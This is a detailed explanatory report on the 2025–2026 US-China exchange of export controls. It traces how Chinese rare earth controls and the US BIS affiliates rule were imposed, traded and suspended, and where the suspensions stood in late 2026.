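# Rare earth leverage and US chip export controls: the November 2025 suspension and its aftermath

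## Chip export controls and rare earth controls up to the summer of 2025

In November 2025 the United States and China each suspended for one year export controls they had announced only weeks earlier. The American rule extended US trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The Chinese rules tightened control over rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. The question is whether the Chinese threat caused the American suspension, and whether the two countries' dependence on each other's exports now deters Washington from imposing new controls on AI computing power or only delays them.

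The November 2025 suspension was the second such exchange between the United States and China that year. Between April and July, each government had cut off goods that the other could not easily replace, then eased its restrictions in return for the other easing theirs.

### Licences, lists and goods made abroad

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale abroad. Most goods don't need one. When a licence is required, the exporter applies, and officials can approve or refuse the application, attach conditions, or delay a decision, which can itself harm the exporter. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a March 2026 survey of semiconductor and information technology companies in which 56 percent reported that US licence reviews averaged more than 180 days and 54 percent said the delays had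 lost them business.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. One of its lists names products, mostly "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses. Another, the Entity List, names foreign organisations, and anyone selling them US-controlled goods needs a licence. CSIS counts about 10 Chinese additions a year from 2014 to 2018, 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. An entry covers only the organisations it names, so an unlisted firm can buy on behalf of a listed one. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) mentions Chinese firms accused of doing this with chipmaking machines for SMIC, a listed Chinese chip manufacturer. The affiliates rule, the American half of the November exchange, dealt with one version of this problem.

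BIS also claims authority over goods that never pass through the United States. Under its foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad falls under US law if its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, so any manufacturer in the world that used American tools to make Huawei's chips came under US controls. The rule also gives Washington leverage over its allies. According to CSIS, BIS asserted authority over lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls.

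China has built a similar system, in which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announces controls and issues licences. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) traces its legal basis to the Export Control Law of October 2020, which in many respects follows the American model. The law lets Chinese authorities pursue violations abroad and take countermeasures against a country that endangers China's security by "abusing" export controls. Regulations in force since 1 December 2024 added powers over goods that third countries re-export, and MOFCOM used them within days. On 3 December, a day after Washington announced new chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, its first outright ban of this kind.

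### The American controls on AI chips

The US controls that China was responding to began in October 2022, when BIS restricted sales to China of the most advanced processors and the machines that make advanced chips. BIS said China would use them for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses.

Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI processors, responded with versions for the Chinese market. Its A800 and H800 exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which took them below the threshold. In October 2023 BIS closed this loophole by restricting chips according to their total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, and their performance density, roughly TPP per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20. The US government began requiring a licence to sell it in April 2025, then cleared it for sale again that summer.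 In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on, as well as to more kinds of chipmaking machine and 140 Chinese organisations. A final Biden-era rule, issued in January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system to stop Chinese firms from getting AI chips, or renting their computing power, through third countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May.

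American officials presented the chip controls as security policy. According to CSIS, the United States had never before bargained over export controls in trade deals, and had adjusted them when the technology or an adversary's behaviour changed. The Chinese government did not accept this distinction between security and trade policy, and treated the chip controls as economic coercion.

### Why a few cheap metals matter

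Rare earths are seventeen metallic elements with very similar chemistry, which makes them hard to separate from one another. They are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, but deposits worth mining are uncommon. Permanent magnets account for around 95 percent of rare earth consumption by value. The usual high-performance magnet combines neodymium and praseodymium with iron and boron, and manufacturers often add a little dysprosium or terbium. These magnets are used in electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors, data centres and weapons.

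Getting from rock to magnet takes several steps. Miners dig and concentrate the ore, a separation plant splits it into individual oxides, and further plants turn the oxides into metal, then alloy, then magnets. China's share grows along the way. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, from the International Energy Agency, gives the figures for 2024: 60 percent of the mining of magnet rare earths, 91 percent of the refining and 94 percent of the magnets, up from about half of the magnets in 2005. (The refining share slipped to 85 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).)

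A new mine in another country therefore does little for a carmaker if the ore still has to go to China. *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis* (Camba, 2025) makes this point about Africa and Southeast Asia, where even foreign-held mining concessions depend on Chinese refineries. Equipment is another obstacle. According to the IEA, only one supplier outside China sells equipment for grain boundary diffusion, an important technique for improving magnets, and that equipment reportedly costs more than ten times as much. In December 2023 MOFCOM also banned exports of machinery for making rare earth magnets, a ban that the Carnegie paper compares to US restrictions on chipmaking machines.

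All this makes refined rare earths and magnets a chokepoint, a product so concentrated in one country that its government can hurt others by withholding it. The harm comes mainly from shortages, because a car cannot leave the factory without its magnets. Higher prices would do little harm. Rare earths make up less than 1 percent of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would add 0.1 percent to the cost of the car, which manufacturers would gladly pay.

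### From the April tariffs to the Geneva truce

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced a 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods as part of a package of tariffs on most of the world. China announced a matching tariff on 4 April. Within days both governments had raised their rates further, and FreightWaves' *White House says China trade deal reached after 'productive' talks* reports that they reached 145 percent on the American side and 125 percent on the Chinese side.

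On 4 April 2025, China also introduced rare earth export controls that drew less attention than the tariffs but mattered more in the end. The Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* required a licence, with immediate effect, to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement covers the metals, their alloys, oxides and compounds, and certain magnets. Neodymium is not on the list, but samarium-cobalt magnets and neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium are. If customs officers doubt an exporter's declaration, they hold the goods in port while they make enquiries.

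CSIS treats these April 2025 controls as retaliation for the tariffs, and their timing makes any other explanation hard to support. But the announcement cites only national security and non-proliferation, and the controls apply to exports to all countries. Exports of the seven elements and of magnets containing them fell sharply in April and May. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to find magnets, and the IEA reports that some slowed production or temporarily shut plants.

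After a weekend of talks in Geneva, the two governments published a truce on 12 May. Each cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points. Each kept 10 points of the original 34 percent tariff and suspended the other 24 for 90 days. In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), China also promised to "suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures taken against the United States" since 2 April.

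That clause caused trouble within weeks. The statement mentions neither rare earths nor chips, so an American negotiator could consider the April 2025 controls an obvious countermeasure, while a Chinese official could answer that a worldwide licence requirement, adopted on non-proliferation grounds, was not a measure "against the United States". Washington had promised only tariff cuts, and a White House *Fact Sheet* (2025) stated that other US measures would remain in place.

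### Ascend chips, design software and the London deal

On 13 May, one day after the Geneva statement, BIS published its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which warns about Chinese AI chips, including three models of Huawei's Ascend series. The warning is based on the foreign direct product rule. Chinese designers probably used American software for these chips, or the factories used machines derived from American technology. Either would have required a US licence at some stage of design or production, and BIS thought it likely that nobody had obtained one. Anyone who knowingly buys, uses or services such a chip therefore risks breaking US law, with penalties that include imprisonment.

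The warning in the first announcement covered use "anywhere in the world". Swissinfo reported that the Commerce Department later dropped those words, but that the Chinese government was not satisfied and said the American action had seriously undermined the Geneva consensus.

The IEA describes a steep fall in China's rare earth exports over April and May, which began well before the Ascend guidance. CSIS writes that China stopped exporting rare earths entirely after the guidance, but that may be too strong. The Associated Press, in *China Blasts New U.S. Rule* (2025), reported on 15 May that China was lifting a ban on rare earth exports to the United States even as it protested. The licence requirement stayed in place. At the MOFCOM Regular Press Conference of 29 May 2025, a reporter asked under what conditions China would cancel or suspend the April controls. The spokesperson called such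 controls common international practice and referred the reporter to the relevant laws.

Washington then looked for chokepoints of its own. In late May BIS wrote to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three leading suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA), the software that engineers use to lay out and check chips. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), they now needed a licence for any transaction involving a party in China, or a Chinese military user anywhere. BIS imposed the requirement through "is informed" letters, which it sends to individual companies to tell them they need a licence and normally uses as narrow stopgaps. Cadence's letter was dated 23 May, and Synopsys received its letter on 29 May. The administration also restricted exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics that CSIS says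 has no clear security relevance, and suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment.

By the start of June, Trump was accusing China of violating the truce. MOFCOM rejected this and listed the Ascend guidance, the software curbs and a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas as American breaches, according to The Irish Times' *China accuses US of violating trade deal, vows firm response* (2025).

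Trump and Xi Jinping spoke by telephone on 5 June, and negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. A MOFCOM statement on 27 June, carried by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), set out what they had agreed. China would review and approve eligible applications for controlled goods, and the United States would remove a series of restrictive measures "accordingly". American officials said China had agreed to lift its curbs on rare earths, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Beijing Says Its Approving Export Applications to Match US Moves* (2025), but the Chinese statement promised only to process applications under a licensing system that remained law.

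On 2 July, BIS rescinded its letter to Synopsys with immediate effect, 34 days after sending it (Synopsys, 2025). Cadence and Siemens received similar notices. Two days later, Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry says dialogue, cooperation are right way* (2025) reported the resumption of American exports of design software, ethane and aircraft engines. CSIS counts two further American concessions in the June deal: sales of the H20 and an implicit promise to issue no new export controls on China. China issued rare earth export licences, and export volumes recovered over the following months. The negotiators met again in Stockholm at the end of July, and in August the two governments extended the tariff truce.

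### What each government could have learned

For Beijing, the clearest lesson was that it could use its control over magnet exports to win relief from US export controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that former US officials objected because Washington had previously refused to negotiate national security decisions in return for trade concessions. Apart from the H20, however, Washington's concessions in July only reversed restrictions it had imposed in May, and the main chip controls of 2022 to 2024 remained in place. Trivium China (2025), a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, asked in July whether any of those older controls were now negotiable. It was doubtful, though it thought Trump was more likely than any other president to trade them.

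Officials in Washington could have read the events of these weeks in two ways. The software letters seem to have worked, since the leaders spoke thirteen days after the first one and the licences followed. But the United States had also imposed new controls and then given them up to recover magnets that American firms had been buying without a Chinese licence in March. The order of events doesn't show which reading is right, because both governments were applying pressure at once. Trivium had thought the software ban was probably a negotiating tactic, because it was too disruptive to keep up. If Chinese officials thought so too, they had less reason to make concessions to have it lifted.

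The Ascend episode was more awkward for anyone in Washington who wanted further controls on computing power. The three-page guidance formally only explained existing law, but the Chinese government treated it as a breach of the truce. If CSIS is right about the timing, American manufacturers lost their remaining rare earth shipments as a result.

Each government's restrictions gave others a reason to develop alternatives. After the software cutoff, Beijing moved funding to Chinese EDA companies, CSIS reports, and still treated the work as urgent after the ban ended. Magnets made outside China continued to sell at a significant premium after Chinese exports recovered, and premiums like that encourage companies to build competing plants, though slowly. Meanwhile, the April 2025 controls remained in force, and MOFCOM could slow licensing again without announcing a new rule.

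## The rules of September and October 2025 and how they were traded

The truce from the London talks lasted through the summer. BIS issued the affiliates rule on 29 September 2025, and ten days later MOFCOM announced the October 2025 rules, its widest controls yet on rare earths.

### How the affiliates rule works

Until 29 September, BIS applied a "legally distinct" standard. A listing covered the named company and its branches in the same country, because a branch is legally part of the company. A legally separate subsidiary could still buy, even if the listed company owned all of it, unless BIS listed the subsidiary too. According to the new rule in the Federal Register (2025), listed firms could keep founding new companies to do their buying, and BIS had to publish another rule each time it wanted to restrict one.

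The affiliates rule replaced this with an ownership test. If listed parties own 50 percent or more of a foreign company, that company automatically comes under the same restrictions as its owners. The US Treasury has long used the same threshold for financial sanctions, and BIS reasoned that many exporters were already making the necessary checks.

Exporters must count shares that listed owners hold directly or through other companies, and add together the stakes of all listed owners. Listed owners are parties on the Entity List, parties on a separate BIS list of military end users, and certain people and firms under Treasury sanctions. According to Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), a law firm's client briefing, this goes further than the Treasury's own practice, which does not always add up stakes held by owners under different kinds of sanctions.

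Suppose firms A and B are both on the Entity List. Selling A anything subject to US export law requires a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse. Sales to B require a licence only for products on the BIS control list, and BIS decides those applications case by case. Company C is not on any list itself, but A owns 25 percent of it and B owns 30 percent.

Together the two listed firms hold 55 percent of C, so C is restricted. It is subject to the same terms as whichever owner is more tightly restricted, in this case A, even though A holds the smaller stake. An exporter therefore needs a licence to sell C any US-controlled item and should expect a refusal.

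Now suppose C owns half of company D, and D owns half of company E. Because C is restricted, its 50 percent stake in D counts in full, so D is restricted too, and so is E by the same reasoning. The rule does not multiply the percentages down the chain, which would give A and B only 27.5 percent of D and 13.75 percent of E. Davis Polk compares the rule to a light switch because a company is either restricted or not, and if it is, every company it half-owns is restricted too.

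Finally, if A owns 25 percent of company F and B owns 20 percent, their combined 45 percent is below the threshold, so F is not automatically restricted. But BIS treats a significant minority stake as a "red flag", which obliges the exporter to check that the goods will not end up with A or B. An exporter who knows that F has a listed owner must also find out the exact percentage, or apply for a licence if it can't (unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies). Where company ownership is hard to trace, the duty to establish the percentage could matter as much as the threshold.

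The 50 percent threshold can also exempt a company in which a listed firm holds most of the economic interest. Davis Polk cites an example from the Treasury's guidance in which a listed firm owns 49 percent of Company A and 40 percent of Company B, and Company A owns the other 60 percent of Company B. The listed firm's economic interest in Company B is about 70 percent, but Company B is not restricted because Company A falls just under the threshold, so its stake is not attributed to the listed firm. BIS had not said explicitly that it would follow this reading, though Davis Polk thought it likely.

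An exporter who sold to a restricted affiliate by mistake still broke the law, since ignorance affected only the size of the penalty. Exporters could no longer rely on the government's screening list alone, because it names listed parties but not the companies they own. The ownership test also applied to the foreign direct product rule, so the limits on supplying Huawei with foreign-made chips now covered companies that Huawei half-owned. The test did not apply to American subsidiaries of listed firms.

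BIS issued a temporary general licence, a standing permission that needs no application. It let exporters keep dealing for about two months with affiliates in allied countries, and with joint ventures in most other places if the partner was American or from an allied country. The licence's expiry date was 28 November in the rule's introduction but 1 December in its legal text. Goods already on their way on 29 September could still be delivered until 29 October. An affiliate could also ask BIS for an exemption.

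Wholly Chinese-owned subsidiaries in China got no such grace period, so their suppliers needed licences at once. According to Davis Polk, a lapse in government funding had halted most of the bureau's licensing work at the time. The rule was therefore closer to a ban for these subsidiaries than its wording suggests.

### How many companies it covered

By one estimate, the rule raised the number of restricted Chinese firms from about 1,400 to about 20,000. The larger number comes from WireScreen (2025), a company that maps the ownership of Chinese businesses, which published it on 20 October. Using its ownership database as of 18 October, WireScreen counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities in which listed or sanctioned parties held at least 50 percent, alone or together. It put the number of China-related parties already on the Entity List at roughly 1,300, rather than 1,400, and described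 the increase as more than fifteenfold.

Sources differ on how many Chinese entities were on the list to begin with. The Sun Malaysia's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*, a news report published on the day of the rule, put the number at about 1,100 out of some 3,400 entities on the whole list.

The 20,000 figure overstates the number of potential chip buyers because it includes companies that have closed or lost their registration. WireScreen gave no separate total for active companies, but found that only about a third of listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold. The figure also includes affiliates of military end users and sanctioned parties, while the 1,300 figure covers only the Entity List, so the fifteenfold comparison sets a broad total against a narrower one. WireScreen sells this kind of data to compliance departments, so it has a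 reason to favor a large number.

Other counts support a figure in the thousands. Before the rule came out, Kharon, a competing compliance firm, estimated that it would reach thousands of subsidiaries, almost none of them on any government list, in nearly 100 jurisdictions. The Wire China, WireScreen's sister news outlet, used WireScreen's data and found that Huawei and SMIC together had more than 130 majority-owned subsidiaries.

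BIS expected only 245 extra licence applications a year, even though the rule newly restricted thousands of firms. Many of those firms probably never buy American technology, and a supplier who expects a refusal may drop the customer rather than apply.

### The October 2025 rules, announcement by announcement

MOFCOM published its rules on 9 October in six announcements. It issued Nos. 55 to 58 jointly with the Chinese customs administration, and Nos. 61 and 62 alone. The stated aim was national security. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a MOFCOM spokesperson also presented the measures as a response to the diversion of Chinese materials to forbidden uses and to the American rule of 29 September.

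Two of the six had little to do with rare earths. No. 55 covered superhard materials, such as the synthetic diamond that factories use for cutting and grinding. No. 58 covered advanced lithium batteries, battery cathode materials, graphite anodes and the equipment for making them. Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies* gives the battery threshold as 300 watt-hours of stored energy per kilogram.

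No. 57 added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the seven rare earths that already needed licences under the April 2025 controls, which would have brought the total to twelve of the seventeen. According to Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*, only lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium and neodymium remained unrestricted. (The seventeenth element, promethium, is radioactive and has almost no natural supply.) Neodymium and praseodymium are the two that most magnet buyers need in bulk.

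Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls* lists furnaces, presses, machining tools and diffusion equipment among the items controlled by No. 56, along with spare parts, ores and the chemicals used to separate one rare earth from another. ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls* explains that No. 62 put a licence requirement on technology for mining, separation, metal-making, magnet manufacture and recycling, and barred Chinese citizens and companies from giving substantial help to such work abroad without a licence. With both in force, anyone building a refinery or magnet plant outside China could have needed MOFCOM's permission for the machines, the chemicals and the Chinese engineers, so the two announcements threatened future competitors more than existing customers.

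No. 61 was the most ambitious of the six, and the one closest to American practice. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) calls it China's first use of extraterritorial controls on foreign-made rare earth goods. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company shipping goods from one country outside China to another would need a Chinese licence in any of three situations:

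- The goods contain Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1 percent of the goods' own value.
- Someone made the goods abroad using Chinese rare earths and Chinese rare earth technology.
- The goods came from China in the first place, and the foreign company is re-exporting them.

The list used in these tests included certain magnets, the parts and modules that contain them, and "targets", the material chip factories use to deposit thin metal films. It was based on the seven elements from April, not the five new ones. A $500 motor would meet the 0.1 percent threshold if its magnets contained 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, and a Dutch factory sending that motor to a customer in Taiwan would have to apply to Beijing. Each seller along the supply chain would also have to give the next buyer a declaration of the Chinese rare earth content.

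MOFCOM said in advance that it would in principle refuse applications from foreign military users, and that it would refuse those from companies on its own control and watch lists. No. 61 also had its own 50 percent rule, which extended the refusal to subsidiaries in which a listed parent held half the shares or more. The Chinese rule is much shorter than the American one. It refers to a single parent company and does not mention adding up the stakes of several owners.

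MOFCOM would review applications connected with advanced chips case by case. These covered logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, the machines and materials for making either, and AI research with potential military uses. The United States had been trying to keep much the same goods from China since 2022. If MOFCOM had applied the clause strictly, factories in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States might have had to wait for Chinese approval before receiving parts for chip production.

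The dates on which all this was due to start matter for judging what the two governments later gave up.

| Announcement | Subject | Planned start | Position when suspended on 7 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 55 | Superhard materials | 8 November 2025 | Never in force |
| No. 56 | Rare earth equipment and raw materials | 8 November 2025 | Never in force |
| No. 57 | Five more rare earths | 8 November 2025 | Never in force |
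| No. 58 | Lithium batteries and graphite anodes | 8 November 2025 | Never in force |
| No. 61, re-export of Chinese goods | Listed rare earth items from China | 9 October 2025 | In force for four weeks |
| No. 61, foreign-made goods | Goods with Chinese content or technology | 1 December 2025 | Never in force |
| No. 62 | Rare earth technology and assistance abroad | 9 October 2025 | In force for four weeks |

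The provisions that caused the most alarm, on the new elements and on foreign-made goods, had not yet taken effect when China withdrew them. But the affiliates rule was in force from 29 September to 9 November, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, so companies had to comply with it for six weeks.

### From the tariff threat to the Busan meeting

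On 10 October, the day after the Chinese announcements, Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and new export controls on critical software, both from 1 November. The threatened software controls were much broader than the May restrictions on chip design software.

Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October. According to Pillsbury, they discussed export controls, the threatened tariff, rare earth supply, port fees and American farm exports, so the affiliates rule was one item in a general trade negotiation. Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

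Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first American official to announce the suspension of the affiliates rule, in a television interview that same day. *Was It a Bird?*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the news did not come from BIS, the agency that had written the rule. The rule's public comment period had closed only the day before.

Each government then published its own account of the terms. China's, a MOFCOM spokesperson's remarks on the Kuala Lumpur talks, was out by 31 October. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) on 1 November. The two accounts match on the central exchange but differ on many other points.

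| Subject | White House account | MOFCOM account |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | US suspends it for one year from 10 November | US suspends it for one year |
| October 2025 rules | China suspends them worldwide | China suspends them for one year and will "study and refine specific plans" |
| Earlier Chinese mineral controls | China issues general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | No mention |
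| US tariffs | US removes 10 points of the fentanyl tariffs and keeps the higher reciprocal tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026 | US removes the 10 percent "so-called 'fentanyl tariffs'" and suspends 24 points of reciprocal tariffs for another year |
| Chinese tariffs | China suspends all retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March 2025 | China makes "corresponding adjustments" |
| Port fees and shipping | US suspends its measures for one year; China removes its retaliation and its sanctions on shipping firms | Each side suspends its measures for one year |
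| Farm goods | China buys 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years, and resumes buying sorghum and logs | Agreement on expanding farm trade, without quantities |
| Fentanyl | China stops shipping certain chemicals to North America | Agreement on anti-drug cooperation |
| Individual companies | China ends its investigations of US chip firms and helps restart exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker | Agreement on "individual cases"; China will resolve issues over TikTok with the US |

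Trump had imposed the fentanyl tariffs earlier in 2025 over the trade in chemicals used to make the drug. The port fees came from an American investigation of China's shipbuilding and shipping industries, and China had retaliated with its own measures. Both governments also extended some of their tariff exemptions.

In the White House's account, China conceded far more than it received. China would buy fixed amounts of soybeans, take American firms off its blacklists, and "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. MOFCOM described a more even trade. The first three points of its statement each pair an American step with a Chinese one, and every Chinese promise that the White House presented as one-sided appears later in vaguer language or not at all.

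The White House and MOFCOM accounts differ most on general licences, which let an exporter make many shipments under one permission instead of applying each time. The White House stated that these licences would amount to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023", which would include the April 2025 controls. The MOFCOM remarks contain no such commitment and refer only to the measures of 9 October. The White House's wording also seems to have changed. ExecutiveGov reported early on that the licences would roll back controls "imposed in 2022 and 2025", while the fact sheet now reads "since 2023".

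A general licence grants permission under a control, so issuing one leaves the control in place. The Geneva statement in May had been similarly ambiguous.

The two tariff entries probably describe the same cut, though they may look contradictory. The fentanyl tariffs stood at 20 percent, and removing 10 points left a 10 percent tariff. MOFCOM's phrase, read alone, could suggest that they were removed entirely.

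TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025) reported that Washington would not impose the 100 percent tariff it had threatened on 10 October. The software controls threatened the same day did not take effect on 1 November. Neither government's account mentions them or sales of American AI chips to China.

### The legal acts of November

None of these statements changed the law. The affiliates rule stayed in force for eleven days after Bessent announced its suspension, and an exporter who took the interview as permission to ship during that time would have violated the rule.

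China acted first, on 7 November, when MOFCOM suspended all six announcements with immediate effect until 10 November 2026, as CGTN reported. Nos. 55 to 58 had been due to start the next day. *Announcement of the Ministry of Commerce 2025 No. 62* (2025), on the Chinese legal database ChemRadar, identifies the instrument as Announcement No. 70, which MOFCOM issued together with the customs administration. The suspension applied to exports to every country, so European and Japanese manufacturers also got relief, although China had made the deal only with the United States.

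The American suspension began on 10 November. In BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the bureau removed the affiliates rule from its regulations in one set of instructions and put it back in another, with the second set taking effect a year later. That reverses the usual position after a suspension. Officials did not have to do anything for the rule to return on 10 November 2026, and would have to issue a further rule to stop it, a point that Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) stressed to clients. (The two governments later moved the end dates to January 2027.)

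BIS gave no reason for the suspension in the document. It did not withdraw its finding that unlisted affiliates were a route for diversion, and said it would keep evaluating the security questions they raise. It had not considered the public comments on the original rule, leaving them for later rulemaking, so the suspension was not formally a response to industry complaints.

The old standard for exporters returned the same day. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), revised on 10 November 2025, again advised that a listing does not in itself apply to a separately incorporated subsidiary. A subsidiary that buys as a front for its listed parent is probably still breaking the law, but the government has to discover the arrangement, whereas under the affiliates rule the parent's ownership alone would have been enough to restrict the subsidiary.

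On 11 November a MOFCOM spokesperson called the American suspension an important step in carrying out the Kuala Lumpur agreement. The spokesperson said the two countries would continue to discuss what should happen to the 50 percent rule after the one-year suspension, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025). BIS's notice, published in the Federal Register the next day, already provided for the rule's return.

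## What was suspended, what stayed in force and when the suspensions end

The affiliates rule was due to return on 10 November 2026, but BIS extended its suspension a few days before. On 9 November MOFCOM extended its suspension of the October 2025 rules. Both suspensions now end on 10 January 2027. They cover only the newest controls on each side. Older ones, including the American chip controls and the Chinese licence requirement for seven rare earths, have stayed in force throughout.

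| Country | Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | End date | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Affiliates rule | Suspended for all countries | 10 January 2027 | Rule returns automatically |
| US | Entity List | In force | None | No change |
| US | Controls on AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines | In force | None | No change |
| US | Exporters' duty to check doubtful buyers | In force | None | Ownership checks return with the affiliates rule |
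| US | Port fees and other shipping measures | Suspended | 9 January 2027 | Measures return |
| China | October 2025 rules | Suspended for all countries | 10 January 2027 | All six announcements apply |
| China | April 2025 controls | In force | None | No change |
| China | February 2025 controls on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | In force | None | No change |
| China | 2024 ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended | 27 January 2027 | Ban and stricter checks return |
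| China | 2024 ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force | None | No change |
| China | Ban on dual-use exports to 16 US entities | Suspended, but exporters need a licence | 10 January 2027 | Ban returns |
| China | Restrictions on 11 US entities on the "unreliable entity list" | Suspended, but Chinese firms need approval | 10 January 2027 | Restrictions return |

### The American controls

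BIS's November 2025 notice reversed only the changes made by the affiliates rule. The Entity List and the limits on AI chips and chipmaking machines stayed in force, and BIS could still add names to the list. In November 2026, BIS brought another rule into force, on chips in data centres that serve large Chinese customers.

The suspension applies to all countries, and most organisations on the Entity List are not Chinese. Affiliates of listed firms in Russia or Iran therefore benefited too, although other American sanctions may still block sales to them.

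For now, exporters are back to the older "legally distinct" standard, as Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* explains, and no longer have to calculate how much of a customer listed firms own. Their duty to act on warning signs, which predates the affiliates rule, still applies. Such signs include a buyer who shares an address with a listed company or won't explain what the goods are for.

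The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the extra two months. It reports no findings from the security evaluation that the bureau had promised to continue during the first year, and it again puts off the public comments on the original rule.

The notice is also unclear about exactly when the rule returns. Its summary extends the suspension "through January 10, 2027", which suggests a return on 11 January, but its dates section uses "until January 10, 2027", which could mean the 10th. An exporter with a shipment leaving on the 10th would be wise to assume that the rule applies that day.

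### The Chinese controls

MOFCOM's announcement of the extension was just as brief, giving the new date and no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report. The original start dates for the October 2025 rules have all passed, so if the suspension lapses, all the rules would presumably apply at once, including the licence requirement for goods made outside China, which has never been in force.

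The exchange did not include the April 2025 controls. Trump said after the Busan meeting that the rare earth issue was "settled", but Free Malaysia Today's *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback* reported the same day that the pause seemed to leave the April restrictions in place. Pillsbury also lists a 2025 announcement on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium as still valid.

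The licensing system was still operating in autumn 2026. Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) reports that on 15 October a MOFCOM spokesperson said China was ready to keep easing the approval of rare earth licences for Europe, and hoped Europe would in return help resolve cases involving licences for Chinese entities. MOFCOM was thus using the April controls to bargain with other governments as well as Washington.

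The 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is only partly suspended. 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026), from a Chinese regional news site, reprints the ban's two numbered clauses. The first forbids exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. Under the second, officials will in principle refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and will examine graphite exports more strictly.

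In November 2025, MOFCOM suspended only the second clause, which governed how officials should treat licence applications. The requirement to apply did not come from that clause, so it stayed in force. An American chip company's supplier still needs a licence for Chinese gallium, but officials no longer presume that they should refuse it.

A closing paragraph in the 2024 announcement makes people and organisations in any country liable if they pass Chinese goods to American buyers in breach of the announcement's terms. MOFCOM has not suspended that paragraph. A German trader who resells Chinese germanium to an American missile manufacturer therefore still risks legal action in China. Until 27 January, the trader should be able to resell it to an American civilian manufacturer of optical fibre without being liable under this paragraph.

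That date comes from a separate notice. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported on 24 November that the suspension of the second clause, due to end on 27 November, would be extended to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirmed that the military ban remained in place. MOFCOM has not explained why the dates for these materials are more than two weeks later than the rest.

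### Suspended listings that still require permission

In April 2025 China put 16 American entities on its export control list, which barred Chinese companies from sending them dual-use items. It also put 11 others on its unreliable entity list, which it uses to restrict the business of foreign companies it accuses of harming Chinese interests. According to the White House, China was to suspend or remove such listings under the Busan truce. MOFCOM suspended them rather than removing them, and in November 2026 it extended both suspensions by two months.

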